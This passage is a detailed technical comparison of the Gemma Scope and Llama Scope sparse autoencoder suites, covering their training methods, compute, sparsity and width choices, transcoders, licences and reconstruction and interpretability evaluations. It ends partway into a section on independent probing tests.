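Gemma Scope has over 30 million latents, counting each combination once, and the six SAEs with a million latents account for about a fifth of them. For Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs that cover every layer have a total of 442,368 latents per layer. Llama Scope has 491,520 per layer at the same three sites, plus 163,840 in transcoders, so a researcher who needs only one model of this size gets at least as many latents per layer from Llama Scope. Gemma Scope's advantages are its range of model sizes and the choice of SAEs at each position.

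SAEs of the same width have different expansion factors on the two models because the models' activation vectors differ in size. The 128K SAEs have an expansion factor of 32 on Llama 3.1 8B and 36.6 on Gemma 2 9B, according to the comparison table on the Llama Scope model card by He and colleagues. These are the closest match between the suites. The narrowest SAEs differ more, with factors of 8 for Llama and 4.6 for Gemma 2 9B, so comparing them would favour Llama Scope on reconstruction.

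For Gemma Scope, DeepMind reads attention activations before the block's final linear map. The outputs of all the heads (the parallel units of an attention block) are joined into one vector, so each entry still belongs to a single head. Gemma 2 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and DeepMind reads the output after normalisation, in the form that later layers receive. The residual-stream SAEs in both suites read the running sum just after the MLP has added its output.

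### How DeepMind trained Gemma Scope

To train all the SAEs except those on the instruct model, DeepMind ran Gemma 2 on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. It saved the activations, except those on padding and on the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so DeepMind shuffled the activation vectors in buckets of about a million. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not check.

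DeepMind next divided the activations at each site by a constant $C$, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1. Raw activation vectors can differ in length by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The reconstruction error grows with the square of that length, but the sparsity penalty depends only on the number of active latents, so a penalty that worked well at one layer could be far too weak or too strong at another. Rescaling let DeepMind use the same learning rate and other basic settings everywhere.

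Every threshold started at 0.001, and the decoder columns started in random directions. Each encoder row began as a copy of the matching decoder column, so each latent at first responded to the same direction it added to the reconstruction, but training could change the two separately. The loss was the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent, so a larger $\lambda$ gave a sparser SAE.

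JumpReLU training adjusts each latent's threshold using the scores in a small window around it. If many scores lie just above the threshold, raising it slightly would switch the latent off on many tokens, and training weighs this gain in sparsity against the loss in reconstruction accuracy. A wide window, or bandwidth, gives steady but biased estimates of these effects, and the SAE becomes sparse but loses some accuracy. If the window is very narrow, so few scores fall inside it that the estimates are mostly noise and the thresholds fail to train. DeepMind tried several bandwidths and used 0.001 for all the runs.

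Each training step used 4,096 activation vectors. DeepMind raised $\lambda$ from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of a run on 8 billion tokens, so the SAE could start learning useful directions before the full penalty applied. After every step, DeepMind rescaled each decoder column to length 1. A latent's value then equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, which makes the values of different latents comparable.

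An SAE trained on rescaled activations would normally force users to apply the same rescaling. DeepMind removed this inconvenience after training, using the fact that a latent stays on or off if its score and its threshold grow by the same factor:

$$C\cdot\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(\mathbf{u}) = \text{JumpReLU}_{C\theta}(C\,\mathbf{u})$$

During training, the SAE had also subtracted the decoder bias from its input. Both operations can go into the stored parameters:

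$$\theta' = C\theta,\qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The weight matrices stay the same. Users can feed the published SAEs raw Gemma 2 activations and get a reconstruction on the original scale.

### How OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope

OpenMOSS started from TopK and modified how the SAE chooses its latents, how $K$ changes during training, and which activation function the finished SAE uses.

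Ordinary TopK keeps the latents with the highest scores. If decoder columns can have any length, however, a high score doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose latent A scores 4 and has a column of length 0.5, while latent B scores 3 and has a column of length 1. A adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction and B adds one of length 3, yet TopK with $K=1$ would keep A. Llama Scope multiplies each score by the length of the latent's decoder column before ranking:

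$$\text{latent } i \text{ stays active if } u_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest}$$

With $u_i$ as the score and $\mathbf{d}_i$ as the decoder column, B ranks higher. OpenMOSS let the column lengths vary, so it accounted for them in the ranking. DeepMind didn't need this correction because it held every column at length 1.

All the SAEs in Llama Scope have a target of 50 active latents per token, but training begins with a larger $K$ and reduces it gradually. For the 128K residual-stream SAE at layer 7, OpenMOSS spread the reduction over 78,125 steps. If $K$ were 50 from the first step, only 50 of up to 131,072 latents would contribute to each reconstruction, and latents that were never active would get no gradient to improve them. A larger initial $K$ gives more latents a chance to become useful. DeepMind's slow increase of $\lambda$ has a similar effect, since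 it also starts with a loose constraint on activity and tightens it.

After training, OpenMOSS converted the SAEs to JumpReLU. The first step is to divide each decoder column by its length and multiply the latent's value by the same length. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged and makes the value a direct measure of the latent's contribution. A fixed threshold on these values can then replace TopK's ranking. If the threshold is close to TopK's usual cutoff, about 50 latents will be active on average, with more on some tokens and fewer on others.

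The conversion also makes it easier to monitor a few latents over a lot of text, because a program can check whether a latent is active by computing only that latent's score and comparing it with the threshold. Under TopK, the program would have to compute and rank the scores of all the latents.

The conversion is unlikely to damage reconstruction much, because the average number of active latents stays near its training value. The result still differs from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each latent. The converted Llama Scope SAE for layer 7 applies a single threshold of about 0.169 to all 131,072 latents, so it can't set a lower threshold for a latent that carries useful information at low values, as Gemma Scope can.

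The mixed design explains why the documentation seems to contradict itself. On the model card, He and colleagues list the activation function as TopK, which was used in training, while the configuration on Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* page gives the architecture as JumpReLU, which is used in the published files. Because of this mixed design, and because the suites also differ in model, training text, training length and several other respects, a difference in quality between them can't settle whether TopK or JumpReLU is the better method.

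### Storage and computing

DeepMind's main engineering decision was to save the activations. At 32-bit precision, the activations for every site and layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B took up about 17 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). The longer runs, the 27B model and some spare data brought the total to about 20 pebibytes. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues compared this to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

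DeepMind calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them again. A rough calculation for Llama shows why running the language model repeatedly is expensive. A network needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about six to learn from it. Running the first half of Llama 3.1 8B therefore takes about 7 billion operations per token, while training an SAE on the activations takes 6.4 billion for a 128K SAE and 1.6 billion for a 32K SAE. For narrow SAEs, most of the computation would go into running the language model.

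SAEs train so quickly that disks can't easily read saved activations fast enough. DeepMind could process a batch for a 128K SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. For Gemma 2 9B, a batch of 4,096 vectors with 3,584 entries each takes up 59 megabytes, so a single training run uses about 1.3 gigabytes of data per second. DeepMind had SAEs for the same layer and site share a server that read the data once and sent it to all of them.

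Runs on the same server did not always receive exactly the same data. If one fell behind, the server went through the dataset again to supply the batches it had missed, so the order could differ between runs. This is a minor flaw for anyone comparing two SAEs at different sparsity levels as a controlled experiment. Lieberum and colleagues considered the efficiency gain well worth it.

Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours at 45 milliseconds per batch. At that rate, training one 128K-wide SAE for each of Gemma 2 9B's 126 combinations of layer and site would occupy eight chips for more than four months, and DeepMind trained SAEs at several sparsity levels for each combination. It trained the 16K SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the 1M SAEs on 16 billion, and all the others on 8 billion.

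DeepMind's technical report says Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, while its announcement gives about 15% of the amount for Gemma 2 9B. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and about 4.3 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B (8 trillion tokens). Both percentages therefore give a total of roughly 6.4 × 10²² operations for Gemma Scope. The comparison with Gemma 2 9B leaves out the computing for the larger model whose predictions Google used to train it.

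Like EleutherAI, OpenMOSS generated its activations during training instead of saving them. Lieberum and colleagues noted that this is preferable when a group knows its exact settings in advance or has limited disk space. It suited OpenMOSS, which had one sparsity target for the whole suite, whereas DeepMind wanted to try many values of $\lambda$ and retrain SAEs whenever it liked.

Training wide SAEs also takes several processors, and the two groups divided the work in similar ways. One method gives every processor a full copy of the SAE and a different share of the tokens, but the processors must then combine their gradients after every step, which is slow with a billion weights. The other gives each processor a slice of the latents, so much less information moves between them. DeepMind used full copies for its 16K SAEs and slices for everything wider. OpenMOSS generated activations with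 copies of Llama and trained the SAEs in slices.

The amount of training is much less clear for Llama Scope. On the model card, He and colleagues name SlimPajama as the training text but do not give the number of tokens or the hardware. The number of tokens can be guessed from the length of the phase in which $K$ shrinks, which was 78,125 steps at layer 7. An example in OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the current version of the group's library, sets this phase to a tenth of training. If the same fraction applied at layer 7, and each step used between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, the SAE saw between 0.8 and 3.2 billion tokens. The upper end is below the 4 billion that DeepMind used for its narrowest SAEs. Both assumptions could be wrong, so the estimate is too weak to attribute any difference in quality to shorter training.

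### Choosing a sparsity level

Gemma Scope users have to choose how sparse an SAE to use. DeepMind put the average L0 in the name of each folder. For example, the file path on the model card by Lieberum and colleagues shows that the SAE in the original online demonstration has an L0 of 71. That SAE reads the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and has 16K latents. Other folders hold SAEs for the same layer and width at other sparsity levels.

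A choice of sparsity levels lets researchers check whether a result depends on the sparsity setting. For example, if a latent for deception appears at an L0 of 70 but not at 30 or 150, it may be a product of that setting. This check is useful because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 can blend features that tend to occur together. Llama Scope users have only SAEs with a target L0 of 50, so they can compare widths but would have to train more SAEs to compare sparsity levels. It's hard to say how much this matters, because nobody knows the right L0 for a given layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

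Because Llama Scope has a single sparsity target, all its SAEs use about the same number of latents per token, so comparisons between layers are automatically at roughly equal sparsity. In Gemma Scope, $\lambda$ sets the L0 only indirectly, and the same $\lambda$ can give different L0s at different layers. Someone comparing layers has to look for SAEs with similar L0 in each layer's folder, and may find only approximate matches.

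### Studying how latents split

DeepMind also trained a series of SAEs to study feature splitting, in which a latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to multiple, more specialised latents in a wider one. For example, a narrow SAE might have one latent for mathematics where a wider one has separate latents for algebra, geometry and probability.

Splitting makes it hard to know how wide an SAE should be. Extra latents could represent concepts that a narrower SAE missed, or they could only divide or combine concepts it already had. The sparsity penalty may encourage combinations. If "red" and "car" often occur together, an SAE can activate one latent for red cars instead of two separate latents. This lowers the penalty even if the language model stores the colour and the object separately.

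Gemma Scope includes a series of SAEs for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, DeepMind trained SAEs at six widths, doubling from 16K to 512K, and used the same values of $\lambda$ at every width. Researchers can use the series to see at which width a latent splits. The 1M SAEs at the same layers are not part of the series because DeepMind trained them with a different range of $\lambda$.

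Llama Scope has only two widths, 32K and 128K, so it can show that a latent has split but not how the split developed. Both widths are available at every layer and position, so they could be used to study whether splitting is more common early or late in the network. Gemma Scope allows a similar comparison with its two standard widths (16K and 64K for the 2B model, 16K and 128K for the 9B), and it adds finer detail at one layer per model.

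### Transcoders and attention SAEs

Llama Scope has broader transcoder coverage than Gemma Scope, with transcoders at both widths for every layer of an 8B model. DeepMind trained transcoders only for Gemma 2 2B, with 16K latents at each of its 26 layers. The comparison table on the Llama Scope model card obscures this advantage by listing transcoders among Gemma Scope's positions without noting that the 9B model has none.

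DeepMind trained its transcoders almost exactly like its MLP SAEs, except that it did not initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder or subtract the decoder bias from the input. Both practices rely on the input and the target being the same vector, but a transcoder's input and target are different vectors.

The Gemma transcoders are slightly awkward to use. Gemma 2 normalises the residual stream before each MLP and then multiplies every entry by a learned factor. DeepMind moved these factors into the MLP's own weights before collecting the transcoder inputs, which changes those inputs but not the language model's output. Users have to load Gemma 2 with the same adjustment, or the transcoder will receive inputs on the wrong scale. Lieberum and colleagues included code for this in their report.

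The attention SAEs are the weakest part of Llama Scope. On the model card, He and colleagues mark the 128K attention SAEs as not recommended because many of their latents are inactive. These 32 of the suite's 256 SAEs hold about 4.2 million of its 21 million latents, so the total overstates how many are active. He and colleagues had seen the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, whether the SAEs read the attention heads' outputs before or after the final linear map. They were not certain of the cause at the time. Attention outputs might contain fewer features, in which case widening an SAE would not uncover more.

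OpenMOSS reported a more specific explanation in August 2025. Attention outputs have a low-rank structure, so they vary mostly within a small part of the available space. A latent that starts with a random direction will point largely outside that part and match the activations poorly, so better-placed latents activate instead. The group proposed starting the latents inside that part. The finding came ten months after Llama Scope, too late to influence its attention SAEs. Until someone retrains them, the 32K versions are the safer choice.

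### Licences and training data

Llama Scope has an Apache 2.0 licence, and Gemma Scope has a CC BY 4.0 licence. Under either licence, people can modify the SAEs and use them commercially, as long as they keep the required notices or give credit. Apache 2.0 also includes a patent licence.

The language models have stricter terms, which matter because an SAE is of little use without its model. Gemma 2 comes with Google's own licence and Llama 3.1 with Meta's community licence. A company's lawyers might prefer one licence to the other, but academic researchers have no strong reason to choose either suite based on the licences.

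The training data makes a bigger practical difference. OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on text from SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens, so other groups can train a new SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on text from the same source. They could add a second sparsity level or test a new method against the published SAE. Google has not published the text it used to train Gemma Scope, so an outside group's new SAE for Gemma 2 will differ from DeepMind's in its training data as well as in whatever the group meant to change. OpenMOSS's code repository included a script for replicating Llama Scope SAEs, although OpenMOSS later warned users that the repository's examples were outdated.

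### Instruct and reasoning models

All of the Llama Scope SAEs and almost all of the Gemma Scope SAEs are for base models. The exceptions are DeepMind's SAEs for three layers of Gemma 2 9B instruct. DeepMind trained these on the same kind of documents it used for the base model, not on real conversations, and put a user-turn marker before each document and a model-reply marker after it. It trained on every token except those in the opening marker, whose activations are unusually large and identical in every document.

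The training text is a compromise. It includes the special tokens that introduce a reply, which Goodfire considered important for steering, but no replies or ordinary user requests. DeepMind released these SAEs mainly so that others could study how SAEs for base and instruct models differ.

OpenMOSS also made a separate release of sparse autoencoders for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025) page dates the release to February 2025 and calls it Llama Scope R1. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.1 8B further on answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model.

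The release consists of residual-stream SAEs with 32K latents, trained on three different mixtures of text. The folder names in OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* repository give the amounts:

| Mixture | SlimPajama (general text) | OpenR1-Math-220k (maths problems with written-out reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 800 million tokens | None |
| Mixed | 400 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
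| Reasoning | None | 800 million tokens |

One SAE of this width for a Llama 8B model takes up 1.07 GB at 32-bit precision, so the repository's 103 GB is enough for 96 SAEs, one for each of the 32 layers in each mixture. OpenMOSS published almost no documentation with the files. The README is 31 bytes long, enough for little more than the name of the licence, which is again Apache 2.0.

The three mixtures are the most interesting part of the release because they let researchers change the training text while keeping the language model, width and amount of training the same. Neither main suite allows this comparison. If latents for backtracking or checking an answer appear only in the SAEs trained on reasoning, then SAEs trained on general text are probably a poor basis for studying reasoning models. However, the SAEs had a tenth as much training as most of Gemma Scope, and they are not well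 suited to tracing circuits because the release lacks transcoders and SAEs for attention and MLP outputs.

OpenMOSS, which built the largest Llama suite, made its next suite, Llama Scope 2, for a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* (2026) page dates the suite to April 2026. It combines transcoders with a sparse replacement for attention so that researchers can trace both MLP and attention blocks, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page explains.

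## What the developers measured on their own suites

OpenMOSS and DeepMind both published tests of their own suites, with mostly good results. The results are hard to compare because the two groups used different text, calculated reconstruction quality differently and presented nearly all their results as plots, with few exact figures. Lieberum and colleagues also warned that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

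| Test | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Main test text | 50 million held-out tokens | 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 2.1 million) |
| Sparsity | L0 of about 50 | Several L0 values at each position |
| Reconstruction | Explained variance (mean not subtracted), delta loss | FVU (mean subtracted), delta loss |
| Interpretability | Ratings of 768 latents by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with some manual checks | 405 human ratings; predictions by Google's Gemini Flash for latents from 154 SAEs |
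| Instruct model | About 4,000 logged conversations | 1,024 replies written by the model itself |

Llama Scope's larger sample makes its averages less noisy but doesn't make the test harder, since each group drew its main test text from the same source as its training text.

### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

To check their design, He and colleagues also trained SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, keeping the other settings the same. On the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, the ReLU SAEs used about 150 latents per token. The TopK SAEs used 50 and did as well or better on explained variance and delta loss, so a researcher has about a third as many latents to read for each token. This supports OpenMOSS's choice of TopK over ReLU with an L1 penalty, the oldest method, but it doesn't show how TopK compares with JumpReLU, which DeepMind had introduced three months earlier.

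The evidence for OpenMOSS's own changes to TopK is mixed. Converting the 32 narrow residual-stream SAEs to JumpReLU after training left their sparsity and error nearly unchanged. Starting with a large $K$, in a phase that lasts for the first 10% of training, made training converge faster but to the same final error. The ranking rule that accounts for the length of decoder columns seemed to help more. When OpenMOSS fixed the lengths at 1, as in the original TopK method, the SAE explained at least 0.05 less of the variance. But OpenMOSS suspected bugs in its version of the original method, so the gap may not be real.

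For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues plotted delta loss against L0 to show how much accuracy users give up for a sparser SAE. The curves changed smoothly from layer to layer. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, wider SAEs had lower delta loss at the same L0. OpenMOSS found the same pattern between its 32K and 128K SAEs. DeepMind also found that running both the SAEs and the language model at 16-bit precision made a negligible difference, which is useful for circuit analysis, where several SAEs have to fit in memory at once.

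He et al. examined one case to see whether the extra latents in a wide SAE represent new concepts. They started from a layer 15 latent for historical events that harmed humanity, then collected its nearest neighbours in a narrow TopK SAE, a narrow ReLU SAE and a wide TopK SAE. The 36 latents covered wars, pandemics, climate change and financial crises. Even the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with a maximum of about 0.1 among random directions.

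The wide SAE had a latent for Brexit, and the closest match in the narrow SAEs was a general latent for historical movements. He et al. concluded that wider SAEs learn new features. But feature splitting can also turn a general latent into more specific ones, and a single example can't show how often wider SAEs learn features that narrower ones lack.

The groups got different results on which site is easiest to reconstruct. OpenMOSS's residual-stream SAEs generally did best on every measure, including delta loss, whereas DeepMind's residual-stream SAEs had higher delta loss than its MLP and attention SAEs. OpenMOSS suggested that some features are spread across the outputs of several layers, so each MLP or attention block contains only a faint piece that is hard to learn. That could explain poor reconstruction at those sites, but it's surprising that the errors would harm the model's predictions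 more, given how little one block contributes to the residual stream. The many inactive latents in the wide attention SAEs may account for part of the result.

DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B increased the model's loss more than its MLP SAEs did at the same L0. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including that Gemma uses a different type of MLP, that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders, and that one of the teams made a mistake in its code. The later results in favour of skip transcoders don't resolve the disagreement, because skip transcoders have a different design.

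### Two formulas for explained variance

He and colleagues define explained variance as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}$$

This compares the error with the squared length of the activation vector. FVU compares it with the squared distance from the average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The two denominators are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2$$

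so the Llama Scope denominator is larger whenever the average vector isn't zero. Let $m$ be the share of the mean squared length that comes from the average vector. If both measures use averages over the same tokens, then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{1-\text{EV}}{1-m}$$

Suppose the mean squared length is 100, the average vector accounts for 50 of it, and the SAE's mean squared error is 10. Under the Llama Scope formula, the explained variance is 1 − 10/100 = 0.90. The FVU is 10/50 = 0.20, so under the usual definition the SAE explains only 0.80 of the variance. The difference grows quickly as the average vector gets longer:

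| Share of squared length from the average vector | FVU when Llama Scope's formula gives 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |

An SAE can reproduce the average vector with its decoder bias alone, without activating any latents. With $m = 0.5$, an SAE that did nothing else would score 0.50 under the Llama Scope formula and zero under the usual one. The share $m$ can differ between layers and sites, so no single correction works for the whole suite, and the formula could change which site appears to do best. Readers can't identify the formula from the term "explained variance", because Korznikov and colleagues also use it but subtract the mean first.

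Using the same formula would only partly solve the problem, because the language models and test text would still differ. A Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 100 also activates twice as many latents per token, on average, as a Llama Scope SAE. These differences affect delta loss too, although both groups define it in the same way. A fair comparison would need at least the same text, similar L0s and similar relative depths in the two models.

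### Long documents and unfamiliar text

OpenMOSS trained on documents cut off at 1,024 tokens, but Llama 3.1 is often used on much longer text. To test the SAEs on such text, He and colleagues took the first 8,192 tokens of 166 longer documents from L-Eval, a benchmark for long inputs. Over the last 1,024 of those tokens, the mean squared error was 0.0086, which is 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The error had levelled off by then. This increase is small enough that the SAEs can still be used on long documents, and some of it may come from L-Eval's subject matter rather than the length of its documents.

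DeepMind measured how SAE error changed within sequences of 1,024 tokens. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error rose rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens. It was almost flat after about 100 tokens for attention SAEs and levelled off more gradually for residual stream SAEs. For MLP SAEs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that attention does more as the context grows, while MLPs mostly process short local patterns. Researchers who test an SAE on very short prompts may therefore underestimate its error.

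The type of text also affects reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on several parts of the Pile, a corpus they had not used for training. Delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues attributed the poor result on Europarl to the training text, which was mostly English. Anyone using Gemma Scope to study how a model handles other languages should first check the reconstruction on those languages. OpenMOSS didn't publish a breakdown by language or type of text, so it's unclear whether Llama Scope has the same weakness.

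### Using base-model SAEs on instruct models

Llama Scope tested whether SAEs trained on the base model still work on the chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its developers ran conversations from WildChat, a set of logs from real ChatGPT users, through the chat model and replaced its residual stream at one layer with a base-model SAE's reconstruction. Across both SAE widths and all 32 layers, they found no significant worsening of L0 or delta loss except at the last layer.

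For the 128K SAE at layer 15, delta loss was 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the instruct model. Inserting the SAE therefore reduced the probability of the correct next token by a geometric average of about 15% and 9% respectively. He and colleagues warned against concluding that the SAE fits the instruct model better than the base model it was made for, because predictions on the chat text may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors. The comparison changed both the model and the text, so it can't separate their effects.

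DeepMind's test had a better control because it compared base-model SAEs with SAEs trained on the instruct model. Lieberum and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B instruct write 1,024 replies and inserted each kind of SAE into the model. The base-model SAEs increased the loss almost as little as the instruct SAEs did, but the gap in FVU was larger. The team tentatively suggested that instruction training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. Missing those new features would worsen a base-model SAE's FVU but barely change its delta loss.

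FVU is therefore the more useful warning for anyone interested in chat behaviour. The result also fits Goodfire's finding that latents learned from web text transferred less well to chat. DeepMind may have underestimated the gap, because its instruct SAEs might have reconstructed the replies better if it had trained them on real conversations.

On the users' prompts, inserting a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the loss. This doesn't mean the SAE improved the model, since an SAE can only remove or distort information. Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that instruction training teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type, so there is little reason for its predictions on prompts to be good. The same effect could have reduced the Llama figure of 0.090 if He and colleagues averaged over users' messages as well as replies. Llama wasn't predicting its own writing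 in the replies either, because the replies in WildChat came from ChatGPT.

DeepMind also tried rescaling the instruct model's activations to the average length of the base model's. This reduced L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction very slightly worse, so users can skip that step.

### How interpretable the latents are

Zhengfu He and colleagues sampled 128 latents from each of six narrow residual-stream SAEs, one TopK and one ReLU at each of three layers, for 768 in all. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, described the latent and rated how consistent the pattern was, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The ratings did not differ significantly between TopK and ReLU. The team also checked some of the latents by hand and judged about 10% uninterpretable.

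That figure applies to a small part of the suite. The sample included no wide SAEs, transcoders, or SAEs for the attention or MLP outputs. Reading only the strongest activations also makes latents look more specific than they are. A latent might activate strongly on legal language and weakly on many unrelated things, and the test would miss the weak activations. TopK removes many of these weak activations, but He and colleagues acknowledged that their scores might not reflect that advantage.

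Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind chose 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, covering three designs (JumpReLU, TopK and gated), three layers, three sites and three sparsity levels, all with 128K latents. Five people each rated one latent from every SAE. They saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent mostly represented one thing. The three designs received similar ratings, but with only 135 ratings per design, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The study therefore rules out a large loss of interpretability from JumpReLU but is too small to rank the designs.

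The automated test was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher on average than gated SAEs, but scores varied widely among latents from SAEs of the same design. Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, though without access to the true values while predicting. An explanation that was too narrow could therefore score well but fail on new text.

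Both groups also looked at how often latents are active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a 128K SAE were active on more than a tenth of tokens, which is fewer than 80 latents. OpenMOSS aimed to keep the share below 2%, but this limit has no effect at an L0 of 50. The activation frequencies of all the latents add up to the L0, so at most 500 latents can be active on a tenth of tokens:

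$$\frac{50}{0.1} = 500, \qquad \frac{500}{32{,}768} \approx 1.5\%$$

The groups' counts of inactive latents aren't comparable either. OpenMOSS counted a latent as inactive if it didn't activate in 100,000 tokens, and considered it satisfactory if around 10% of latents were inactive. DeepMind counted a latent as dead if it activated less than once per 10 million tokens. A latent that activates once in a million tokens would usually count as inactive under OpenMOSS's definition but not under DeepMind's.

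### Would a random transformer score as well?

The 2025 finding that SAEs can get similar label scores on trained and random transformers raises a problem for both suites. Heap and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a Llama model to label 100 latents per SAE and test the labels, for each trained model and its randomised copies. At the smallest size, the randomised copies scored noticeably worse than the trained model. At the largest, which is close to the size of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the scores overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the team gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

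That last result suggests an explanation. Even a random network turns a rare word such as "tasks" into a similar activation pattern each time. An SAE can pick out this pattern, and a labelling model can easily describe it. At layer 24 of one randomised model, Heap and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations were all on the word "tasks". Such a latent could earn a high score even though the network has learned nothing about tasks.

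The tests of Llama Scope and Gemma Scope seem open to the same criticism. GPT-4o would presumably give a rating of 5 to a latent that responds to one word, and Gemini Flash could easily predict that latent's values. Heap and colleagues didn't study Llama or Gemma, and they used a different scoring method from either group. But neither developer trained SAEs on a randomised copy of the language model it studied, so neither can say how much of its score depends on what the model has learned.

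DeepMind ran a different control. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested an untrained SAE on the trained Gemma model, and its latents scored markedly worse, though still above zero. This shows that training the SAE improves the score, but it doesn't show that the language model must also be trained. Later experiments by Korznikov and colleagues partly support this finding. When they fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The SAEs that scored almost as well as fully trained ones had decoder columns that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. That limit still left up to 36% of a column's squared length free to point in other directions, so those SAEs could learn a lot.

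Heap and colleagues themselves gave the main reply to the strongest reading of their result. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score doesn't prove that they have found something learned. They also proposed a measure that separates the two cases. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, its token entropy is

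$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained Pythia models, some latents had both high entropy and a high label score, meaning that they responded to many different words with a clear common meaning. The randomised models generally lacked such latents.

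Neither OpenMOSS nor DeepMind reported token entropy, though anyone could calculate it from the published SAEs. Until someone does, individual examples are better evidence than the averages. Llama Scope's latents for wars and pandemics probably respond to varied wording, a pattern that would be hard to get from a random network. The Brexit latent is less convincing, because an SAE could produce it just by detecting the word "Brexit".

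## Independent tests of autoencoders from both families

OpenMOSS and DeepMind tested their suites on different text and with different formulas, so readers can't use their figures to rank Llama Scope against Gemma Scope. A few other teams have run the same test on SAEs for both model families. Their main results usually came from Gemma, and they added Llama to check that the findings weren't specific to one model.

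Some of these teams are not independent of the developers. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who helped make Gemma Scope, co-authored the probing and entity-recognition studies below, and EleutherAI's labelling study includes SAEs that EleutherAI trained. The probing study's result, at least, was not favourable to Gemma Scope.

### Sparse probing on 113 classification tasks

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, for example to detect whether a text message is spam. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few latents should work better on scarce or faulty data than one that uses the raw activation vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

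For each dataset, the team selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

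The main comparison simulated a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each dataset, the team picked the method that did best on validation examples and measured its AUC on separate test examples. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added, so the difference in test AUC measures how much adding SAE probes helps.

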